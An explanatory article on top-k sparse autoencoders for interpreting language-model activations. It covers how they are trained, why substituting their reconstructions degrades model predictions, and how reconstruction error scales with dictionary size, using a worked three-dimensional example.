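# Top-k sparse autoencoders and reconstruction error: why replacing activations with their reconstructions changes what a language model does

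## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does it mean to substitute its reconstruction?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network used to interpret the internal state of a larger one. At each point in its computation, a language model holds a long vector of numbers. The SAE approximates this vector by adding up a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, use SAEs because the chosen directions are often easier to understand than the raw numbers. A top-k SAE uses at most k directions per vector.

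The approximation almost never matches the original vector exactly. This doesn't affect the model when researchers only look at which directions the SAE selected. But some experiments replace the original vector in the model with the approximation, so everything the model computes afterwards starts from the approximation. The model then predicts text worse, often by more than the size of the approximation error would suggest.

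### One vector, many features

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. It turns each token into a vector, called the embedding, and runs a stack of layers over those vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what passes between the layers as a residual stream, which at each position is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map, does its computation, and adds the result back in. What a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a layer near the end of the model can use what a layer near the start added.

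An *activation*, written x, is the vector that the model holds at one token position and one layer. In most of what follows, x is the state of the residual stream at that point. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, which is few for the amount of information it carries. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, by the 2021 paper's count, the earlier layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The stream's individual coordinates also have no special status, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

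A *feature* is a property that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space containing x, and that the model registers the feature by adding a multiple of that direction to the stream. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these almost perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions.

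In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They trained very small networks to compress five artificial features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

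Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 also produces a value of about 0.31 along each neighbour. A nonlinear step that removes small and negative values can remove this interference if few features are active at once. Sparsity therefore makes the scheme workable, and it is also the reason to expect that a short list of directions could describe any one activation. The networks were tiny and the data synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks. SAEs are built on the assumption that much of it does.

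### Latents, reconstruction and error

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes x and computes one number for each unit of the SAE's code. These units are the *latents*, and there are usually far more of them than x has dimensions. In the top-k version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to OpenAI's GPT-2 small and GPT-4, the encoder keeps the k largest of these numbers and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then builds the *reconstruction*:

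x̂ = b + Σ z_j d_j

Here z_j is the value of latent j, d_j is its *decoder direction* (a vector in the same space as x), and b is a constant offset. Training sets the directions and the offset. Only the values z_j change from token to token, and at most k of them are nonzero.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to about 34 million latents on activations from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They used an older design that encourages sparsity with a penalty instead of fixing k. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any one token.

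Templeton and colleagues call the units of the code "features", as many papers do. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call them "latents" instead, because whether a latent matches a feature of the model is what researchers hope to establish. The survey describes an experiment that gives some support to this caution. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some far more frequent than others, and trained SAEs on these activations. Two common designs reproduced about 71% of the variance, but only 7 to 9% of the true directions had a close counterpart among the SAE's own. The best design reached 43% on the same activations. When every direction was equally frequent, the two common designs matched just 3 of the 3,200, while a top-k SAE found nearly all of them. An SAE can therefore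 reconstruct activations well whether it has found the right directions or missed most of them.

Whatever the latents mean, the part of x that they fail to reproduce is the *reconstruction error*, e = x − x̂. Rearranged, this gives

x = x̂ + e

which is exact, and exact for any SAE, good or bad, because e is by definition whatever remains. It does not depend on the superposition hypothesis either. What researchers disagree about is how much attention e deserves. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes the residual stream as this same sum and then analyses x̂ alone, on the assumption that a well-trained SAE captures the dominant systematic structure. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, keep both terms. In their maps of how a model arrives at an answer, the reconstruction error appears as a component of its own, an *error node*, next to the latents.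 When they deleted the error nodes of the residual stream from those maps, the model's performance on the task fell severely.

### A three-number example

In a simple example, an SAE with three latents reconstructs the three-dimensional activation x = (3, 2, 0.5). Its decoder directions are unit vectors along the three coordinate axes. There are no offsets, the average activation is zero, and k = 2.

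The encoder measures how far x extends along each direction and gets 3, 2 and 0.5. With k = 2, it keeps the two largest values, 3 and 2, and sets the third to zero. The reconstruction is x̂ = (3, 2, 0) and the reconstruction error is e = (0, 0, 0.5).

Real SAEs have many more latents than the activations have dimensions, so the latents' directions cannot all be perpendicular, and the error is seldom a single omitted latent. The small case is useful because we can see exactly what the reconstruction left out.

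The standard measure of a reconstruction's quality is *explained variance*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations, with both averaged over many tokens. Variance here means the squared distance of x from the average activation. Dividing by it fixes the scale, so that an SAE that returned the average activation for every token would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. Some papers instead report the ratio itself, called "fraction of variance unexplained" or "normalised mean squared error".

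In the example the average is zero, so the variance of this single activation is its squared length, 9 + 4 + 0.25 = 13.25. The squared error is 0.25, so the SAE leaves 0.25 / 13.25 = 1.9% of the variance unexplained and explains 98.1%. The error looks larger without squaring, since the length of e is 0.5 / 3.64, or nearly 14%, of the length of x. The explained variance is also higher than is typical for SAEs on large models. Templeton and colleagues reported at least 65% for each of their three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet.

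### Measuring what the model does

Explained variance compares two vectors inside the model. To find out whether the difference between them matters, one has to look at the model's predictions, usually with one of two measures.

*Cross-entropy loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over tokens. With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and 1.39 if the probability was 1/4. A lower loss is better. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss.

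*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the altered model's probabilities q for the next token with the original model's probabilities p, by summing p log(p/q) over the whole vocabulary. It can be computed without knowing the correct token, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, the cross-entropy loss on it is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.42 because the other two probabilities have changed. This is a reason to record both measures, as Gao and colleagues do, and as *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) does for SAEs that cover several layers.

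### Reading, substituting, editing

Researchers do quite different things with a trained SAE, and the reconstruction error meets a different fate in each.

The mildest is to *read the latents*. The model runs as usual on x, so its output doesn't change, and the SAE is applied separately to see which latents are active. Templeton and colleagues used this method to find a latent whose strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, with weaker ones on similar bridges and tourist sights. Gao and colleagues used it more systematically. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, they fitted a simple classifier to each latent in turn and recorded how well the best single latent did. Reading the latents can miss whatever lies in e, and it cannot establish that the model uses the property a latent tracks.

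*Full substitution* changes the model's computation. The model runs normally up to the chosen layer, where the SAE encodes and decodes the activation x. The reconstruction x̂ then replaces x, and the later layers run on x̂ without the error e. The usual purpose is to test the SAE. If the reconstruction holds everything that the later layers need, the predictions should barely change. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) treats the resulting change in cross-entropy loss as a common way of grading SAEs. In an early example, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that substitution at layer 2 alone, with no latents edited, raised the perplexity of Pythia-70M, a small open model, from 25 to 40. This is a rise of about 0.47 in cross-entropy loss, and it means that the model's typical probability for the correct next token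 (the geometric mean) fell from 1 in 25 to 1 in 40.

An *error-preserving edit* has a narrower purpose, which is to test what one latent does. The researcher changes the latent's value and adds only the resulting change in the reconstruction to x, leaving the rest of the activation, including the error e, as it was. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with a method of this kind. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, describes clamping the latent to a chosen value and then adding the original reconstruction error back to the SAE's output. A useful check is that an edit that changes nothing gives the model back exactly x. Full substitution fails this check because it turns x into x̂ even when every latent is left alone. Keeping e has a drawback, though, because if the SAE has captured a feature only in part, some of that feature will remain in e, which the edit does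 not change.

In the three-number example, with the second latent as the one to switch off, the later layers receive the following:

| What the researcher does | Vector passed to the later layers |
|---|---|
| Reads the latents | (3, 2, 0.5) |
| Substitutes the reconstruction, with no edit | (3, 2, 0) |
| Switches off latent 2 and keeps the error | (3, 0, 0.5) |
| Switches off latent 2 and substitutes the reconstruction | (3, 0, 0) |

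The last row combines an edit with a substitution, so its activation differs from the original in two ways. The researcher intended only the edit.

Full substitution discards e by design. In the example, the reconstruction has an explained variance of 98.1%, and the missing 1.9% is the entire third coordinate. Any later computation that depends on that coordinate now receives a zero, here and on every other token where the third latent is the weakest of the three. Explained variance doesn't show whether such a computation exists, because it depends only on x and x̂, which are computed before the layers that would use the third coordinate run. The question is how, and how often, such a small loss causes a large change in what the model predicts.

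## How is a top-k sparse autoencoder trained?

To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, record the activation x at one layer for every token, and fit the SAE to those vectors. The language model stays fixed. The standard training loss, like explained variance, depends only on x and its reconstruction x̂, so training gives no extra weight to the components of x that the later layers rely on. This is part of why replacing x with x̂ changes what the model does.

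### Encoding, decoding and the loss

The encoder starts by subtracting a learned offset, b_pre, from x. It then takes the inner product of the result with one learned vector per latent. These vectors are the rows w_j of a matrix W_enc, and the inner products are the latents' *pre-activations*. The TopK function then keeps the k largest and zeroes the rest:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

The decoder is linear. Its matrix W_dec has the decoder directions d_j as columns, and it adds back the offset that the encoder subtracted:

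x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

This is the same weighted sum of directions as before, in matrix form, with b_pre as the constant b. The loss on one token is the squared length of the reconstruction error,

L = ‖x − x̂‖² = ‖e‖²

and training lowers the average of L over many tokens. There is no separate term for sparsity, because TopK already guarantees it.

Makhzani and Frey introduced the selection rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) to find out how effective sparsity is by itself. Earlier methods had combined sparsity with special activation functions, sampling steps and penalties. Makhzani and Frey used linear hidden units, kept only the k largest activations, and tested the result on two image datasets, MNIST and NORB. About a decade later, Gao and colleagues applied the rule to language-model activations.

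Implementations differ a little. The code of Gao and colleagues also sets any negative value among the top k to zero, but this makes no visible difference to training because the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained top-k SAEs on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and ranked the pre-activations by absolute value rather than signed value.

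### Which parameters receive gradient

Training adjusts the encoder rows w_j, the decoder directions d_j and the offset b_pre. After each batch of tokens, it moves every parameter a small step against the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter. For a latent j that TopK selected, differentiating L gives

∂L/∂d_j = −2 z_j e

∂L/∂w_j = −2 (d_j · e)(x − b_pre)

If TopK does not select a latent, the gradients for its encoder row and decoder direction are both zero. The latent's value is zero, so its decoder direction contributes nothing to x̂. A small change to its encoder row would also leave its value at zero, unless the change moved it into the top k. The gradient does not account for that exception because it treats the selection as fixed, so it does not show whether a different set of latents would have reconstructed x better.

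The offset b_pre belongs to no single latent and can receive gradient from every token.

In the three-number example, x = (3, 2, 0.5), k = 2 and e = (0, 0, 0.5). Latent 1 has the value 3, so the gradient for its decoder direction is −2 · 3 · (0, 0, 0.5) = (0, 0, −3). With a step size of 0.01, descent moves d₁ from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0.03). Latent 2 has the value 2 and the gradient (0, 0, −2), so d₂ moves from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0.02). The encoder rows of both latents stay where they are for now, because e is perpendicular to d₁ and d₂, which makes d_j · e zero. If we hold the offset at zero, the same activation now gives

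x̂ = 3 · (1, 0, 0.03) + 2 · (0, 1, 0.02) = (3, 2, 0.13)

and the squared error has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.14.

Latent 3 already points exactly along the missing component, but it gets no gradient from this token. Instead, the two selected latents tilt towards that component.

Whether d₁ stays tilted depends on the other tokens. On a token with x = (3, 2, −0.5), the gradient for the original d₁ would be (0, 0, 3), which cancels the one above. Averaged over the training text, the gradient for d₁ is −2 times the mean of z₁e. Training therefore tilts d₁ toward any part of the error that regularly occurs with latent 1, but not toward parts that vary independently of it. This improves reconstruction but makes the latent harder to interpret, because d₁ no longer represents a single feature.

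### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

Before top-k SAEs, the usual way to get a sparse code was to add a penalty to the loss. The encoder used a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and the loss was

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j|

The sum of absolute values is the *L1 norm* of the code, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of nonzero latents, called L0, but this count changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. The L1 norm has one, but it also grows with the size of each value, so training can lower the loss by shrinking the values of active latents as well as by activating fewer of them.

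The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a latent whose direction has unit length and is perpendicular to the others. Suppose that x extends a distance a along this direction. The squared error alone is smallest at z = a, but with the penalty the quantity to minimise is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is smaller than λ/2. Every active latent is therefore too small by the same amount, λ/2, an effect called *activation shrinkage*.

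With λ = 1 in the three-number example, the best values are 2.5, 1.5 and 0. The same two latents are active as in the top-k version, but the error is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Its squared length is 0.75, three times as large as before, and two thirds of that comes from the two active latents.

Gao and colleagues tested trained SAEs for shrinkage. They ran the encoder on an activation and recorded which latents were active. Then they held that set and the decoder fixed and searched for the non-negative values that minimised the squared error. In the toy case, this refinement would raise the L1 values from 2.5 and 1.5 to 3 and 2 and leave the top-k values unchanged. In trained ReLU SAEs, it similarly raised the values on average, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. In trained top-k SAEs, the corrections were smaller and were not consistently upward or downward.

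The test also showed that refinement closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the ReLU and top-k SAEs. Refinement corrects only the values, so the rest of the gap must come from the choice of latents or from the directions themselves. Refinement also improved the top-k SAEs, both in squared error and in the language model's predictions on the reconstruction, so their encoders do not compute the best values even for the latents they select. This is expected, because the encoder computes each value with one inner product, regardless of which other latents are active, but when decoder directions overlap, the best value for one latent depends on the others. Some of e could therefore be avoided with the same latents and the same k.

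Top-k also makes sparsity easier to control. To get an average of 50 active latents with an L1 penalty, a researcher has to train several SAEs with different values of λ and check how many latents are active in each. With top-k, the researcher sets k = 50. This also makes SAEs easier to compare, because two SAEs with the same k have the same sparsity.

### Dead latents

Unselected latents get zero gradient, so a latent that seldom reaches the top k seldom learns. Meanwhile, the active latents adapt to the data and displace it from the top k on more and more tokens. The main loss cannot directly make it active again. *Size Doesn't Matter*, discussed below, describes a 2026 recipe in which an SAE has 65,536 latents and uses 80 of them on the average token, so a token trains about one latent in 800.

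Gao and colleagues call a latent *dead* if it has not been active on any of the last 10 million tokens. When they trained a 2-million-latent SAE on GPT-2 small without measures to prevent dead latents, up to 90% of its latents died. The problem also occurs without top-k. They point out that the 34-million-latent SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was trained with a sparsity penalty, had only 12 million live latents. An SAE with many dead latents takes as much compute to train as if all its latents were live, but it reconstructs activations only about as well as a smaller SAE.

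Gao and colleagues found that two measures account for most of the improvement. One is to initialise the encoder to match the decoder. They choose the decoder directions at random and set each encoder row parallel to the decoder direction of the same latent, so that W_enc begins as the transpose of W_dec, up to scale. The two matrices then train separately. Each latent initially responds to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction, which would not happen with unrelated random vectors, so selecting it is useful from the first step. This initialisation also lowered the reconstruction error substantially.

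The other measure is an *auxiliary loss*, AuxK, which gives dead latents something to learn from. After the main reconstruction, the k_aux dead latents with the largest pre-activations (typically 512 of them) produce a second output, ê, through the same decoder. Their target is the reconstruction error of the live latents:

L_aux = ‖e − ê‖²

The full loss is L + αL_aux, with α typically 1/32. The encoder has already computed all the pre-activations, so the auxiliary term adds only about 10% to the training compute. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) specifies that e is a fixed target in its version of this loss. No gradient flows back through e, so the auxiliary loss trains the dead latents to fit the error without training the live ones to leave an error that is easier to fit.

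Suppose latent 3 in the example is dead and has the direction d₃ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), with the same vector as its encoder row. Its pre-activation on x is 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 1.6, which ranks third behind 3 and 2, so it still gets no gradient from the main loss. The auxiliary loss compares ê = 1.6 · (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0, 0.96, 1.28) with e = (0, 0, 0.5). The gradient for d₃ is about (0, 3.07, 2.50). The part of this gradient along d₃ only changes its length. Descent on the remainder, (0, 0.77, −0.58), rotates the latent away from the second axis, which latent 2 already covers, and towards the third.

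The auxiliary loss doesn't place a latent in the top k. Even if latent 3 came to point exactly along the third axis, with a pre-activation of 0.5 on this token, TopK would still exclude it. The latent becomes active again only if the third coordinate is large enough on some other token to put it in the top k; otherwise it stays dead.

With both measures in place, 7% of the latents were dead in the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports an independent comparison of SAEs trained with and without the auxiliary loss, on vectors that represent medical texts in a search system rather than on a language model's internal activations. Without the auxiliary loss, an average of 2,713 of the 9,216 latents (29%) were dead at k = 64 and 1,296 (14%) at k = 128. With it, the averages fell to 38 and 184. Each average covers only three training runs, and the uncertainty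 on the lower figures is large (±116 and ±153), but the drops are large enough to leave little doubt that the number of dead latents fell. Increasing k also reduced the number of dead latents. At k = 256, only 4% were dead even without the auxiliary loss, because more latents receive a gradient on every token when k is larger.

This suggests another remedy, starting with a large k and lowering it. Makhzani and Frey lowered k from 100 to 15 during training because they had seen hidden units die. Cheng and colleagues lowered k from 200 to 20 over the first half of their first pass through the data, though they give training stability as the reason.

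### Fixing the lengths

A latent's contribution to x̂ is the product z_j d_j, so doubling the length of d_j and halving z_j leaves the reconstruction unchanged. With an L1 penalty, training can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking every z_j and lengthening every d_j to compensate, without making the code any sparser. To prevent this, SAEs with an L1 penalty need decoder directions of fixed length or a penalty that takes the length into account.

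Gao and colleagues describe the length constraint as optional for top-k SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty that longer decoder directions could lower. They still rescale every decoder direction to length 1 after each step because they found that this lowers the error slightly. They also remove the part of each gradient that is parallel to its decoder direction. Rescaling would undo that part of the step, but the parallel gradient would still distort the running record of past gradients that the optimiser, Adam, uses to set its step sizes. In the worked update above, rescaling turns d₁ = (1, 0, 0.03) into approximately (0.9996, 0, 0.03), and the tilt remains.

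The scale of the inputs matters because the loss is a squared length. If the SAE misses the same fraction of two activations and one is ten times as long as the other, the longer one contributes a hundred times as much to the loss. Some tokens, most often the first in a text, have extremely long activations. Gao and colleagues therefore subtract from each activation the mean of its own coordinates and scale the result to length 1 before the SAE sees it, which gives every token the same weight. They measure their reported errors on these normalised vectors.

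Alibaba's Qwen team excluded activations with extremely large norms from the training data for *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs trained on its own models. The team found these outliers mostly in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. Because SAEs trained this way get little training on such activations, they may reconstruct them poorly when their outputs replace the model's activations at every position.

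### Changing k after training

An autoencoder trained with one value of k can be used with another, because the encoder computes all the pre-activations and TopK can keep more or fewer of them. Gao and colleagues found that the error kept falling for values slightly above the training k, then rose substantially as k increased further, with a milder effect on the language model's predictions. They interpret this as a kind of overfitting to k.

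The toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose that training continues on the single activation (3, 2, 0.5) until d₁ and d₂ have tilted far enough to supply the missing 0.5 together. The reconstruction with k = 2 is now perfect. If the encoder has hardly changed, latent 3 still has a pre-activation of about 0.5. With k = 3, its contribution adds to what the other two already supply, because training never required the latents below the cut-off to fit together with those above it. The reconstruction becomes (3, 2, 1), which is as far from x as the original reconstruction was.

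A remedy that Gao and colleagues call *Multi-TopK* is to train with more than one k at once. From the same pre-activations, the SAE makes one reconstruction with k latents and another with 4k, and the loss is

L(k) + L(4k)/8

where L(k) denotes the squared error of the reconstruction with k latents. In the example, the second term would penalise the overshoot. It also gives gradient to the latents ranked between k and 4k, which the ordinary loss leaves out. These two terms were enough to make the error fall steadily as k rises, over the whole range that Gao and colleagues tested. The price was a slightly larger error at the original k.

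Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, extended this with a loss called HierarchicalTopK, which averages the squared error over every number of latents from 1 up to a maximum K. Each reconstruction adds one latent's contribution to the previous reconstruction, so a single pass produces all of them. Using only every eighth reconstruction worked just as well. They trained one such SAE with K = 128 on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, and compared it with ordinary top-k SAEs trained separately at k = 32, 64 and 128. The single SAE matched or beat each of them when run at the same k.

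That result is better than the small loss that Gao and colleagues reported for Multi-TopK, though it comes from one layer of one model. When Balagansky and colleagues ran a top-k SAE trained at k = 128 with a lower k, it reconstructed worse than an SAE trained at that lower k, and many more of its latents became almost inactive, firing on fewer than one token in 100,000. The hierarchical SAE kept significantly more latents in use.

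### BatchTopK

TopK uses the same number of latents, k, for every token, although a token in the middle of a technical argument may need many and the marker at the start of a text almost none. Gao and colleagues listed this among the limitations of their method and suggested constraining the average number of active latents instead.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces a variant of TopK that lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest pre-activations across the whole batch, so the average is still k per token. The rest of the training, including the auxiliary loss, is the same as for TopK.

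A batch might contain the activation (3, 2, 0.5) from the example and a second activation, (0.4, 0.2, 0). With k = 2, four values are kept across the batch. TopK keeps two per token, 3 and 2 from the first and 0.4 and 0.2 from the second, which leaves a total squared error of 0.25. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values in the batch, which are 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.4. The first activation gets three latents and the second gets one, and the total squared error is 0.04. However, BatchTopK compares raw sizes, so a token can take many of the latents just because its activation has an unusually large norm. The scale of the inputs therefore affects the selection as well as the loss.

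Pooling has an awkward consequence. Whether a latent is active on one token now depends on which other tokens happen to be in the batch, and nobody wants that when analysing a particular sentence. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace BatchTopK with a fixed threshold:

θ = the average, over many batches, of the smallest positive activation that BatchTopK kept

In the batch above, the smallest kept value is 0.4. At inference, a latent is active if its pre-activation reaches θ, regardless of the other tokens. This rule has the same form as a *JumpReLU*, an activation function that sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. SAEs trained with JumpReLU from the start learn a separate threshold for each latent, using a penalty on the number of active latents and an approximate gradient to handle the jump at the threshold. The number of active latents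 can also vary between tokens in these SAEs, but a researcher has to search for the penalty strength that gives the desired average.

Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with an average k of 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models. The number of latents it used varied by token, from one on some tokens, many of them start-of-text markers, to more than 80 on others. BatchTopK also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU on both models. At k = 16, replacing Gemma's activations with BatchTopK reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less than using JumpReLU reconstructions, but at k = 32 and 64 it did not, despite the lower error.

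Using one selection rule in training and another at inference could add error, but the effect was small when Balagansky and colleagues measured it in SAEs with 64 active latents. Replacing per-token top-64 selection with a fixed threshold lowered the explained variance of an ordinary top-k SAE from 0.858 to 0.851 and raised that of a BatchTopK SAE by about 0.001.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) extends the same pooling across layers in transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing its input. All layers share one limit on the number of active latents, so some layers can use more than others.

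### Recipes in 2025 and 2026

Most recent top-k recipes are variations on the one Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) explicitly follows their training except for BatchTopK selection and, in its own new variants, a different way of scoring latents. Its auxiliary loss has the same weight, 1/32, and the same 10-million-token threshold for dead latents. The loss uses 2,048 dead latents at a time, half the dimension of the activations. This agrees with the rule of thumb of Gao and colleagues, who chose 512 for GPT-2 small because it is a power of two close to half of 768, the dimension of that model's activations.

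*SynthSAEBench* (2026), which trains SAEs on artificial activations with known features, also sets the number to half the dimension. It scales the auxiliary loss down when few latents are dead.

The settings that remain vary a good deal:

| Recipe | Language model | Latents | k | Training tokens | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 16, 32 or 64 on average | 1 billion | 0.0003 |
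| Balagansky and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 65,536 | every value up to 128 | 1 billion | 0.0008 |
| *Size Doesn't Matter* | Qwen3-8B | 65,536 | 80 on average | 500 million | 0.00005 |
| Cheng and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65,536 | 200, lowered to 20 | 108 million, in 4 passes | 0.001 |

All four training setups use Adam. The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, varies by a factor of 20, and the three SAEs with the same number of latents include both the highest and lowest rates. Gao and colleagues kept the rate constant. *Size Doesn't Matter* reduces it over the last fifth of training and *SynthSAEBench* over the last third. The last row describes the SAE that Cheng and colleagues trained on text in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. They trained another on text without such reasoning. They used only mathematical problems for both, so training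 did not encourage either SAE to develop latents for anything else.

*Qwen-Scope* trains a separate SAE on each layer of seven Qwen models. The SAEs use plain TopK with k = 50 or 100, and have 16 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions, or up to 64 times as many for some models. The paper reports that, with the auxiliary loss weighted at 1/32, almost all of these SAEs ended training with a negligible number of dead latents.

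Some public SAE collections use JumpReLU instead of top-k. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope as top-k, and Google's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 as JumpReLU, like the collection it introduces. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers all layers of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, its training adds a penalty on the number of active latents and another that prevents latents from being active too often. It also includes a version of the *Matryoshka* loss, which other researchers had found to reduce "feature absorption", where a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a more general one should cover.

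Deciding when to stop training is hard because the reconstruction loss can level off while the decoder directions are still changing. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained top-k SAEs from different random starting points on the activations of a small transformer built for a modular-arithmetic task, and measured how closely their decoder directions matched. The loss had levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but the match kept improving for more than 1,000 passes and settled at an average cosine similarity of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical directions. Liu also found that the loss levelled off first in SAEs trained on three Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters. A researcher who stops when the loss levels off may therefore get directions that another run would not reproduce, even though both runs leave about the same error.

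## What does the reconstruction leave out?

The same reconstruction error can have different causes. In the three-number example, the error is (0, 0, 0.5) because TopK excluded the latent for the third axis. If the SAE had no latent for that axis, the error would be the same. Raising k to 3 removes the error if the latent exists and has no effect if it doesn't.

At least four kinds of loss can contribute to e:

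- On a crowded token, more than k of the SAE's latents would be useful, and TopK drops the weakest.
- The dictionary has no latent for some features, for example because they are rare in the training text.
- The SAE selects a suitable latent but gives it the wrong value, or the latent's direction is slightly off.
- Part of the activation may not be a sum of a few directions at all.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark write this down as a model of the activation. They assume that x is a sum of n sparse features, with directions y_i and values w_i, plus a remainder Dense(x) that no short list of directions can describe. The SAE has learned m of these features, with approximate directions ŷ_i and values ŵ_i. Leaving the offset aside, subtraction gives

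e = Dense(x) + Σ_{i ≤ m} (w_i y_i − ŵ_i ŷ_i) + Σ_{i > m} w_i y_i

The middle sum contains all the errors in features the SAE has learned, including those from crowding, because a feature that TopK drops has ŵ_i = 0. The last sum contains the features that have no latent.

We don't know the true features of a real language model, so we can't compute these terms directly. Researchers instead change one thing about the SAE and measure how much the error falls. For example, BatchTopK lets tokens with many active features use more latents, and it reconstructs better than TopK at the same average k, so some of the error e comes from tokens with more active features than k allows.

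Training SAEs on narrower text provides evidence that some features have no latent. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 activations from Google's Gemma 2 models, using only clinical text (195,000 questions and answers). These SAEs explained up to 20% more variance than SAEs trained on broad data. An SAE trained on general text seems to use most of its latents for common patterns, and the same method can learn much of what it misses in medical text. Some of the gain may also come from medical text being more uniform and so easier to reconstruct.

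Engels and colleagues tested how much the encoder contributes to the error. They kept the decoder of trained SAEs and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search that adds active latents and adjusts their values along the way. The search used as many latents on each token as the original encoder had. The unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5%. A greedy search can miss the best combination of latents, so a perfect encoder might reduce the error further, but most of it would probably remain.

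### The scaling law and its floor

If missing latents were the main problem, a large enough SAE would solve it. Gao and colleagues measured how the error changes with size by training top-k SAEs on GPT-4 with different numbers of latents n and different values of k. They fitted this formula to the error at the end of training:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

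L is the fraction of variance unexplained. The constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085.

At a fixed k, the first exponential is proportional to n raised to the power β_n + γ ln k. This exponent is about −0.16 at k = 32 and −0.22 at k = 128, so doubling the number of latents cuts this part of the error by about 11% at k = 32 and 14% at k = 128.

The second exponential doesn't contain n, so adding latents can't reduce it. This is the floor:

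exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

At k = 32 it equals exp(−1.61), or about 0.20, and at k = 128 it equals exp(−1.73), or about 0.18. For an SAE with 16 million latents, the formula gives:

| k | Part that shrinks with more latents | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

These values come from the fitted formula, not from separate measurements. According to the formula, the floor already accounts for most of the error at 16 million latents. At k = 32, ten times as many latents would lower the total error only from 0.30 to 0.27. Quadrupling k lowers the floor by only about 11%.

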